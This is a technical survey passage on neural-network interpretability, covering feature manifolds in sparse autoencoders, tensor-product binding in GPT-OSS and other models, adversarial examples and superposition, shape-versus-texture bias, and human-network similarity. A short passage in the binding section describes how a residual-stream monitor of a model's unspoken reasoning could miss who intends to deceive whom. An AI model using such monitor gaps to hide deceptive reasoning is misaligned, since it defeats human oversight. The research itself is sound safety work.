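A sparse autoencoder assumes that features are single directions, so it tends to cut a curve into pieces. Suppose a feature is a circle with a radius of 1. Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, could reproduce every point on it exactly. But reproducing a point halfway between right and up takes two of them, with a total activation of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it takes an activation of only 1. At every point between the four directions, the sparsity penalty again favours the more specific latent.

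A dictionary that uses one latent at a time would need 32 latents to approximate every point on the circle to within a tenth of the radius, although two numbers specify a point exactly. Each latent might get a sensible label, such as "Tuesday" or "about 45 characters into the line", but none of the labels would refer to the circle.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that cover the curve for line length, with about two active at a time. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65. The researchers consider the features and the curve two correct descriptions of the same thing, but they say that describing the computation only through the features adds needless complexity, which they call a complexity tax.

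The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. They first trained probes for quantities they had thought of themselves, but the model does not represent those quantities clearly. For example, they had not known to separate the length of the current line from the width of the lines. Engels and colleagues also started from a dictionary, grouping latents with similar directions and looking at the shape each group formed.

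Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how autoencoders represent manifolds in general, which are smooth shapes such as curves or surfaces. An autoencoder can represent a curve using a small set of latents that are all active together, or using many latents that each cover a short stretch. They found that real autoencoders mix the two, dividing some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others several times over.

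They argue that this explains some known problems with dictionaries. If there are many equally good ways to divide a curve, autoencoders with different random seeds will divide it differently. Strengthening one latent can also push an activation vector off the curve instead of along it, which would make steering unreliable. This explanation is plausible for quantities such as length and temperature, but less convincing for the unstable latents that Gerasimov's group found in GPT-2, because those mostly responded to fragments of words, which have no obvious order to form a curve.

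### Whether these shapes contradict the linear hypothesis

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has one direction, but a feature represented as a circle does not. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah replied that the hypothesis combines two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that features combine by addition, with stronger features having longer vectors. He thinks the second claim is more important, and a circle can satisfy it. The model can add the vector for "Tuesday" to the vectors for other features, and make it longer or shorter without changing which day it represents.

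On this view, each point on the circle has its own direction, and the whole circle is a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. A probe or steering vector for "Tuesday" still works. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, since each one lies in a plane.

The disagreement is then about whether to treat the circle or its points as the basic unit. Olah suggested that the circle would be more natural if the model also used positions between the days, for example by representing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that Mistral does this, since its representation of "very late on Monday" was slightly closer to Tuesday than its representation of "very early on Monday" was.

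Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly and came to the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the vector for a day by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are between 44° and 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. The model represents the time of day mainly along a separate direction, almost at right angles to the circle. Moving a day's vector around the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour for a train, but moving it along the part of the time-of-day difference that lies outside the circle shifted the prediction by one or two hours.

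Gupta and colleagues also looked at almost 33,000 passages of ordinary text that ended in the name of a day. The vectors formed seven clusters, with almost nothing between them. When they moved a vector steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days, so the model behaved as if there were seven separate states.

Bhalla and colleagues had seen smooth changes when they moved the same model's vectors from Wednesday to Thursday in a later layer. The two results are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues also found smoother changes close to the output. There the vector mostly represents what the model is about to write, so changing the mixture of two days can gradually shift the probabilities from one to the other, even if the model does not use values between them.

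A dictionary with seven latents may therefore describe the days of the week quite accurately. It would still leave out their order, which depends on the angles between the seven directions and which a model needs to compute what day is two days after Monday. Ten latents would describe line length more crudely, because a line can have any number of characters, so ordinary text fills the curve much more evenly.

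## Symbol-like structure in the vectors of language models

A day of the week or a line length is a single quantity, which a network can represent as a point on a circle or a curve. A sentence is harder to represent because its meaning depends on which of several things does what. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its concepts, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. Cognitive scientists call the problem of linking each thing to its role the binding problem. It also arises in arithmetic, where 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and in logic, where "if P, then Q" does not mean "if Q, then P".

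A network could have one feature for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object, the kind of scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. But it would need a separate feature for each noun in each position, so 10,000 nouns in 20 positions would require 200,000 features.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient solution in trained networks. They hypothesize that networks learn, without being designed to, something close to a 1990 scheme invented by Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's four authors.

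### Multiplying a word by its position

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky gives each thing, or filler, a vector f, and each position, or role, a vector r. He binds a filler to its role by multiplying every number in f by every number in r, which produces a grid of numbers called the tensor product (or outer product), f ⊗ r. He represents a sentence as the sum of the grids for its parts.

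Suppose cats is (1, 2), dogs is (3, 1), subject is (1, 1) and object is (1, −1). The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. The table lists each grid's top row, then its bottom row.

| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Object | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) |
| Sum | (4, −2), (3, 1) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

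The two sums differ, so the scheme distinguishes the sentences. With these role vectors, the left column of each sum is cats plus dogs, (4, 3), which is all plain addition would give. The right column is the subject minus the object, so its signs flip when the nouns are swapped.

To read out the subject, we use the vector (0.5, 0.5), whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Its dot products with the rows of the first sum are 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2, which gives (1, 2), or cats. The vector (0.5, −0.5) reads out the object in the same way, giving (3, 1), or dogs. The readout is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than dimensions, the roles interfere, much like the features in the pentagon, though the readout can still be accurate.

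A network's activations form a list rather than a grid, and nothing makes the network use these particular axes. McCoy and colleagues therefore add a linear map:

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The matrix W stretches, rotates and resizes the grid to fit the network's vector, and b adds a constant. A person looking at the resulting numbers would probably see no pattern, but a later layer could still recover the fillers with a matrix multiplication.

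The representations of cats as subject and cats as object share the vector for cats. A network that has this vector and the vectors for the two roles has the parts it needs to represent either combination.

### Replacing an encoder with an equation

The group tested the hypothesis with a method called DISCOVER. Their running example is a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder turns the list into 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list using only those numbers. The group trained ten copies, and all of them reversed every list in the test set correctly. DISCOVER then has three steps:

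1. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles might be. Here the fillers are letters, and one option for the roles is each letter's position counted from both ends.
2. They fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output is as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. For new lists, they feed the equation's output into the original decoder and count how often it writes exactly the right answer.

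With positions counted from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, while counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. An equation with no positions also failed. Another scheme defined each letter's role by its two neighbours. It did worse than counting from both ends even though it had 729 roles instead of 21, so the number of adjustable parameters can't explain the success.

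The group repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks that depend on the order of the letters. Average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations and above 99% in the rest. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, so that the input order no longer mattered, the equation without positions worked fairly well too.

These results are informative because the equation could easily have failed. If roles are positions from the left, for example, it requires that

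h(Q M Z) − h(Q S) + h(V S) = h(V M Z),

and an arbitrary encoder has no reason to obey this.

### Seven language models

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2019) had already used the method on earlier kinds of network in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor-Product Representations*, and warned that training might not be enough to produce robust structure. Language models trained on ordinary text are therefore a more demanding test.

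A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop at the end, which the model computes after it has processed every word. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that transformer the equation's output in place of the vector. They did this at five layers in each of seven open models.

The transformer perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" from both the model's own vectors and the equation's. For lists of three to five nouns, the equation's vectors worked about as well as the model's own. For more complex sentences, the equation's vectors surprisingly worked better in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The transformer reconstructed 96% of these sentences from the equation's vectors, but 71% from the model's own.

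McCoy and colleagues think that the real vectors contain a noisy version of the structure and that the equation produces a clean one. This is plausible, because the transformer was trained only on real vectors and must have learned to rely on something the equation also produces. But the equation has the advantage of receiving the exact words and positions as input, while the full stop's vector contains only what the model has kept of them. The higher score also does not show that everything the equation leaves out is noise.

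This kind of equation may leave out a good deal. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted one to simple sentences. It explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to turn texts into vectors. For language models, they report only that it explained over 60%.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

A newly trained transformer did the reconstructing, so these results do not show that the language models themselves use the structure. To test this, the group had GPT-OSS perform six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They replaced its vectors at every token in the part of the prompt that varied, in all 25 layers, and had the model generate its answer from the replacements.

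The roles were specific to each task, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in the list called x". The equation for each token included that token and all earlier ones. With these roles, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as with its own vectors, and the largest average drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Versions that included only the current token did worse, so the vector for a word also seems to contain information about the words before it.

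The score after the replacement can be good even if the model does not bind fillers to roles. With enough dimensions, fitting the equation can produce a separate entry for every word in every position, the solution that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an artificial encoder that assigned an unrelated random vector to each combination of word and position. The equation approximated the encoder well, though the encoder had no systematic binding.

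They therefore withheld some combinations while fitting the equation. For example, the fitting data might leave out C in third place but include C elsewhere and other letters in third place. The equation failed completely on withheld combinations from the artificial encoder. Someone who knew only which n words and positions were left would have a 1/n! chance of guessing the correct arrangement, which is below 1% for n = 5. With five combinations withheld, the equation was right 86% to 90% of the time on full-stop vectors from three of the language models.

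For GPT-OSS, the table shows accuracy when two combinations are withheld, where guessing would give 50%. The figures come from the examples the group used to tune the method.

| Task | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out 7 + −6 × 3 | 43% |
| Syllogisms | Draw a conclusion about painters and gamblers | 94% |
| Code | Predict what a short Python function returns | 100% |
| Passive | Rewrite a sentence in the passive | 100% |
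| Present tense | Change "recognized" to "recognizes" | 100% |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | 100% |

Arithmetic was also the exception in the final tests. The group did not establish why the equation failed there, but GPT-OSS may represent numbers in arithmetic in some other way, such as the circles that smaller networks use. The good results depended partly on penalizing the equation for using many dimensions. Without this penalty, accuracy on the full-stop vectors fell to zero.

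### Moving an adjective

If a sentence's vector is a sum of parts, it should be possible to change one part without changing the others. When GPT-OSS reads "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers subtract the equation's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the one for "clever" as the object's adjective. The model then behaves as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

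In the present-tense task, moving an adjective between subject and object worked 98% of the time, and moving a prepositional phrase worked 89%. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

The edits could have worked just by changing a word's position in the sentence. To check, the group compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth to eighth position. One moves it from a phrase about the subject to the object, and the other moves it from the object to a phrase about the object. If only position mattered, either edit would work on either sentence. With prepositional phrases, the wrong edit succeeded at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", it succeeded up to 61% of the time, so word order seems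 to have some influence there.

The group also tried editing only the vectors for the word itself. This was nearly enough to replace one word with another, but much less effective for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about its role across many tokens.

### How far the evidence goes

McCoy and colleagues describe the structure of networks' vectors without explaining how it arises, and they do not claim that networks compute tensor products. The equation can also reproduce several related binding schemes, so a good fit does not show which one a network uses.

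A more serious concern is that the researchers choose the roles. For GPT-OSS they wrote programs that label each word's grammatical position, or each number's place in a calculation, and they supply these labels to the equation, so part of the input's structure has already been worked out. The group replies that fixing the roles lets them study how a network represents structure separately from what it represents, and that many reasonable choices of role fail. An earlier version of the method also learned the roles automatically. But a successful set of roles may contain distinctions the network doesn't make, and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks the best set was larger than its closest competitor.

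A short conventional program could solve any of the six tasks. The sorting networks suggest that networks represent order when the task requires it, so we should expect networks to show symbolic structure on symbolic tasks. McCoy and colleagues accept that most uses of language also involve looser, statistical judgements, which they have not tested.

Other researchers have found similar structure with different methods. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) studied a network trained on the board game Othello. They treated the 64 squares as roles and "empty", "current player" and "opponent" as fillers, and could read the state of each square using products of 67 learned vectors. A separate probe direction for each combination of square and state would have required 192 vectors.

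*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that did not use tensor products. The researchers took a prompt in which Beth's mother is Alice and replaced the activations for Beth with those for Eve, from a prompt in which Eve's mother is Daisy. The models then gave Alice as Eve's mother. The relationship stayed in place while the name attached to it changed, as binding should allow.

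### Distributed and symbolic at once

In the sums for cats and dogs, every number depends on both nouns, so no single number stands for either of them. This makes the representation distributed. It is also symbolic, because a later layer can recover both nouns exactly and move either one to the other role. Evidence for one description is therefore not evidence against the other.

Tensor products do not fully answer the philosophers. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, objected that a network need not use them, so they do not explain why thought has to be systematic. Hadley doubted that any existing network would do better by this standard.

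Trained networks often fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. They suggest that training may organise only the combinations in the training data. If so, someone studying those combinations would find a neat system and could wrongly expect it to cover new ones.

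They conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them, which is close to what Smolensky argued in 1988. The edits fail about 10% of the time, which fits this view, though some of those failures may come from the equation rather than the model.

Common tools can miss this structure even where it is present. Zhang and McCoy showed that a sparse autoencoder can describe their sentences well with one latent for each word in each role. This takes 159 latents for five verbs and 77 occupations that can each be subject or object. As with the latents for coloured shapes, the list doesn't show the parts that the combinations share.

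Reading a model's vectors as words can also lose information about who did what to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words and hope to use for monitoring a model's unspoken reasoning. They gave three models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and tested whether a probe could identify who had acted on whom. The probe was right about 98% of the time when it used the full vector at the end of the sentence, but about 58% of the time when it used only the part that translates into words (chance is 50%). A monitor limited to this part might detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without revealing who planned to deceive whom.

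Even with the full vector, a probe trained on some pairs of nouns scored below chance on a new pair. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores to the design of the test, but tensor products would also make such a transfer difficult. In the worked example, swapping the nouns reverses the vector "cats minus dogs", while swapping a driver and a passenger would reverse a different vector. A researcher therefore can't expect to find one direction that identifies the subject of every sentence.

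## Image features that people share with networks and image features they cannot see

Labels such as "V shape" or "sadness" are useful only if a network divides up the world roughly as people do. Researchers can check this in vision networks by showing people and networks the same pictures and comparing their answers. Networks sort photographs of everyday objects much as people do, but they can also classify pictures using patterns that people can't see.

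### Training on labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a network gets it wrong. A photograph of a dog may look the same to a person after the change, but the network classifies it as a cat. An attacker with access to the weights can easily find such a change by following the slope of the output with respect to the pixels, as in feature visualisation, while staying within a small distance of the original image.

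Many researchers regarded these errors as quirks of the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they come from real patterns in photographs, which networks learn because the patterns help to predict the label. One of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. They trained a network on the training photographs in the usual way.
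2. For each photograph x, they picked a target class t, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent each class to another.
3. They searched within a small distance ε of x for the picture x′ with the lowest loss L(x′, t), so that the network assigned it to class t.
4. They labelled the changed picture t. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

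A person would learn nothing useful from such a training set. The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

The 43.7% is the more striking result because a network that relied on the visible content of the pictures would do worse than guessing. If every dog has the label "cat", the visible content predicts the training labels perfectly, but the network would then call ordinary dogs cats. When the target classes are chosen at random, the visible content should predict nothing, although Gabriel Goh found that the changes leave a faint visible trace of the target class, which raises accuracy slightly.

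Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns for a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of min over δ of y f(x + δ) > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Suppose a feature adds some of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture and subtracts the rest, and the total averages 10 for cats and −10 for dogs. That is about 0.003 per number on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too faint to see. If the numbers otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total has the right sign for about 82% of pictures. But an attacker who shifts each number by 0.01 can move the total by 31, which turns a typical cat's 10 into −21. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent,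 so this is only an illustration of how a pattern can be both informative and easy to reverse.

Training a network only for accuracy rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, whether it is a tail, a pair of ears or a faint pattern. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that methods which force explanations to look natural can hide evidence the model uses. This may apply to feature visualisation, where some of the fine noise that researchers suppress could be part of what the neuron detects.

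### Whether the invisible patterns are real features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the patterns are useful for anything except predicting labels. They used another of Ilyas's constructions, which starts from an unrelated image and changes it until a trained network's last-layer activations match those for a chosen photograph. The resulting image contains mainly non-robust features if the network is an ordinary one, and mainly robust features if it was trained to resist attacks.

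They then trained new networks on each kind of image in four ways. One used labels, and the other three learned without them by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. To score each network, they trained a linear probe on its activations and divided the probe's accuracy by the accuracy it reached after training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

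Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of training. This limits what we can conclude from Ilyas's experiment about networks in general, but the result still holds. The patterns do predict the labels of ordinary photographs, and an explanation of a network has to include any shortcuts the network uses.

The patterns may also be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with features people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that people shown adversarial images and a choice of labels guessed the machine's label well above chance for most of the images.

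A different explanation is that adversarial examples come from superposition, the storing of features in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues had found that their toy networks became easier to attack as superposition increased, though they hesitated to extend this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Suppose a feature's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising one of those by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the feature's reading, and raising all 50 adds 0.25. Ordinary images seldom activate so many overlapping features at once, but an attacker can choose an image that does.

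In toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and that training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. They could not control superposition in ResNet-18, a real image network, so they relied on indirect evidence. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed its activations better when it had been trained to resist attacks, and a strong attack raised the number of active latents in the last stage from about 126 to 351. This evidence is weaker because attack-resistant networks' activations might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as varying along fewer directions.

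In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap between features in image networks by passing everything through a narrow layer just before the output. When the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to share two dimensions, the overlaps between the class directions largely predicted an attack's effect on the classes it did not target, with a correlation of 0.89. An attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

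The superposition account has to explain why Ilyas's second network could classify ordinary photographs. If the changes exploited only an accident of how the first network stored its features, the second network should have learned nothing about real dogs from them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes activate combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. If so, the two accounts overlap, because the changes carry real information about the classes even if superposition determines which changes work.

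### Texture and shape

Some differences between people and networks involve things that everyone can see. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They asked people and convolutional networks to put each picture in one of 16 categories, and calculated

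shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had 22.1%, and its top answer for the elephant-skinned cat was "Indian elephant." GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, had 31.2%. These results don't rule out a V-shape interpretation of neuron 4e:55, since a network can represent a shape in its middle layers even if texture determines its answer.

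The training data do little to make a network rely on shape. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet category among its top five answers 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

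Later models came closer to people on this measure. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match up to then. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used image generators as classifiers and found a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that training on images with captions also raises shape bias, but not to the human level.

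The shape bias measure has problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also found that people agreed poorly about which texture a picture contained, so people may have chosen shape partly because they could not identify the texture. Shape bias also depends on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could give any ImageNet category, they matched the shape in 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, for a shape bias of 16%. When only the test's own categories counted, the same networks matched the shape in 20% of the same pictures and the texture in 30%, for a shape bias of 40%.

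Tests that set shape against texture also show only which one a network favors, and the network might depend heavily on both. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, therefore removed one kind of information at a time. A basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small shapes such as eyes and wheels. With the 6 by 6 grid, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

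Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mainly on local shape. But shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more of the picture than smoothing does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to allow for this by measuring how well simple image statistics still separate the categories after each change. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

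1 − J(changed) / J(original).

When Jiang and colleagues matched the damage done by blurring and by distorting shapes, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which again suggests that texture matters more. However, they also replaced the shuffling with a smooth warping of the picture, and four of the five networks already did worse with blurring before the damage was matched. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the new way of disrupting shape as to the matching.

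A high shape-bias score can also be misleading. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures still relies on small, texture-rich patches. Removing the texture from the background of the test pictures raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as that training did. The gap between people and networks has narrowed, but a single shape-bias score is a poor measure of how much it has narrowed.

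### Which of three objects is the odd one out

To find out which properties people use when they compare objects, researchers show them three pictures and ask which is least like the other two. THINGS, a public database, contains 4.7 million such choices made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

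There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of these objects, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers fill in the rest with a model of the properties behind the choices. In the method that *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) describes, each object gets a list of numbers, none below zero. The similarity sᵢⱼ of two objects is the dot product of their lists, and the chance that people keep i and j together, leaving out k, is

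exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)).

Training adjusts the lists until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible, while keeping most numbers close to zero.

Suppose the three dimensions are "animal", "vehicle" and "red", with a fox at (2, 0, 1), a cat at (2, 0, 0) and a fire engine at (0, 2, 1.5). The fox and the cat have a similarity of 4, the fox and the fire engine 1.5, and the cat and the fire engine 0. The model predicts that about 91% of people will pick the fire engine as the odd one out. Someone who cared more about colour might have the fox at (0.5, 0, 2), the cat at (0.5, 0, 0) and the fire engine at (0, 0.5, 3), and would pick the cat.

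The dimensions are not specified in advance. Rotating all the lists together would leave every dot product unchanged, so without further constraints the individual numbers would mean as little as the coordinates of the residual stream. The method rules out most rotations by forbidding negative numbers and favoring zeros. The published model for THINGS has 66 dimensions, as *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) notes, and people can name most of them.

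A vision network can do the same task. The researcher computes the dot products between the network's activation vectors for the three pictures, and the picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. In 2025 Florian Mahner, Martin Hebart and colleagues collected such choices from VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and recovered about 70 dimensions from them, about as many as for people. Some concerned meaning, such as whether something is an animal, and others concerned appearance, such as colour or texture. Appearance dominated in the network, whereas people relied mainly on meaning. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, judging by the images that scored highest on it, but it left out many animals and included some non-animals.

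Changde Du and colleagues, also in 2025, asked language models 4.7 million of these questions. ChatGPT-3.5 was given only words, while Gemini Pro Vision was given the pictures. The models' choices yielded 66 dimensions that were mostly easy to name and grouped objects much as people's do. Unlike VGG-16, these models relied more on meaning than people did, while people combined meaning with appearance. Both models are now old, but the contrast with VGG-16 suggests that what a network learns from affects how it weighs meaning against appearance. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this, in which agreement with human concepts depended more on the training signal than on a model's size.

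People's similarity judgments also vary, so networks have no single fixed target to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's 1977 evidence that these judgments change with context and can change when the two things being compared swap places. A dot product, by contrast, gives the same result in either order.

### Whether networks converge

If networks are learning about the same world, they might come to represent it in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. In their view, as models improve, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar, even when one model handles images and the other text. Barez and colleagues list the hypothesis among the core hypotheses of interpretability research.

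Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models by giving pictures to the former and their captions to the latter. For each of about a thousand picture-caption pairs, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but even the highest agreement was only about 16% of neighbours, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

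Theiss and colleagues proved that networks computing the same function can have nearly unrelated similarity tables, so good performance alone does not guarantee this agreement. Any convergence has to come from the data and the training. Stevinson and colleagues found strong convergence between networks that shared a design but started from different random weights. The networks arranged the image classes in similar ways, with "cat" close to "dog". In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one text model into those of another without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two models' arrangements had little in common.

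Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging. Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that networks can score as more similar just because they are larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different models still placed the same items near each other. Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that the match between image and text representations weakened considerably when they compared millions of items instead of about a thousand. A spaniel's nearest neighbours among a thousand pictures may be dogs of any breed, but among millions they are other spaniels in similar poses, so two models have to match in much finer detail.

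Even if networks converged strongly with one another, they might not converge on human categories. Adversarial examples that fool one network often fool another trained on the same labels, so both networks can give an image the same label when people would label it differently.

### The same label from different evidence

These findings fit together if people and networks often give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a person and a network each take a weighted sum of three kinds of evidence and answer "cat" if the total is positive. The person gives shape a weight of 0.9, texture 0.1 and a faint pixel pattern 0, while the network gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

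| Picture | Shape | Texture | Faint pattern | Person's total | Network's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cat with elephant skin | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Cat after an invisible change | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

In ordinary photographs, the three kinds of evidence nearly always agree, so people and networks nearly always give the same answer. Odd-one-out experiments use such photographs, so they can show that a network groups cats with dogs but not which evidence it used. Geirhos and Ilyas made pictures in which the kinds of evidence conflict, and people and networks give different answers for these.

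A label such as "cat" can therefore be right for nearly every photograph a researcher tries and still be a poor guide to what the network would do with an unusual one. Networks trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels tend to have neurons that are easier to interpret, but they classify ordinary photographs less accurately. Ilyas's account predicts this loss because the training stops the network from using patterns that help it classify. The superposition account predicts it too, because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features.

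## Chess concepts that AlphaZero had and grandmasters lacked

AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. This makes it a better test than vision networks of whether a network develops human concepts on its own. Vision networks learn from photographs that people took and labels that people chose, so some overlap between their categories and ours is unsurprising. Any familiar chess concepts AlphaZero developed cannot have come from people. It was also strong enough that any concepts it had and grandmasters lacked might be worth learning.

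AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The search uses the network to explore sequences of moves and replies, then chooses a move.

### Probing for concepts people already had

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts using linear probes. A probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that a researcher fits to predict something about the input:

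g(z) = w · z + b.

Here z is the activation vector for a position. To look for the concept "the player to move still has both bishops", the researcher writes a short program that labels each position 1 or 0. The researcher then adjusts w and b until the probe predicts these labels as well as possible, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. For yes/no concepts, the probe also applies the function σ to the sum. If the probe is also accurate on new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that one dot product can extract.

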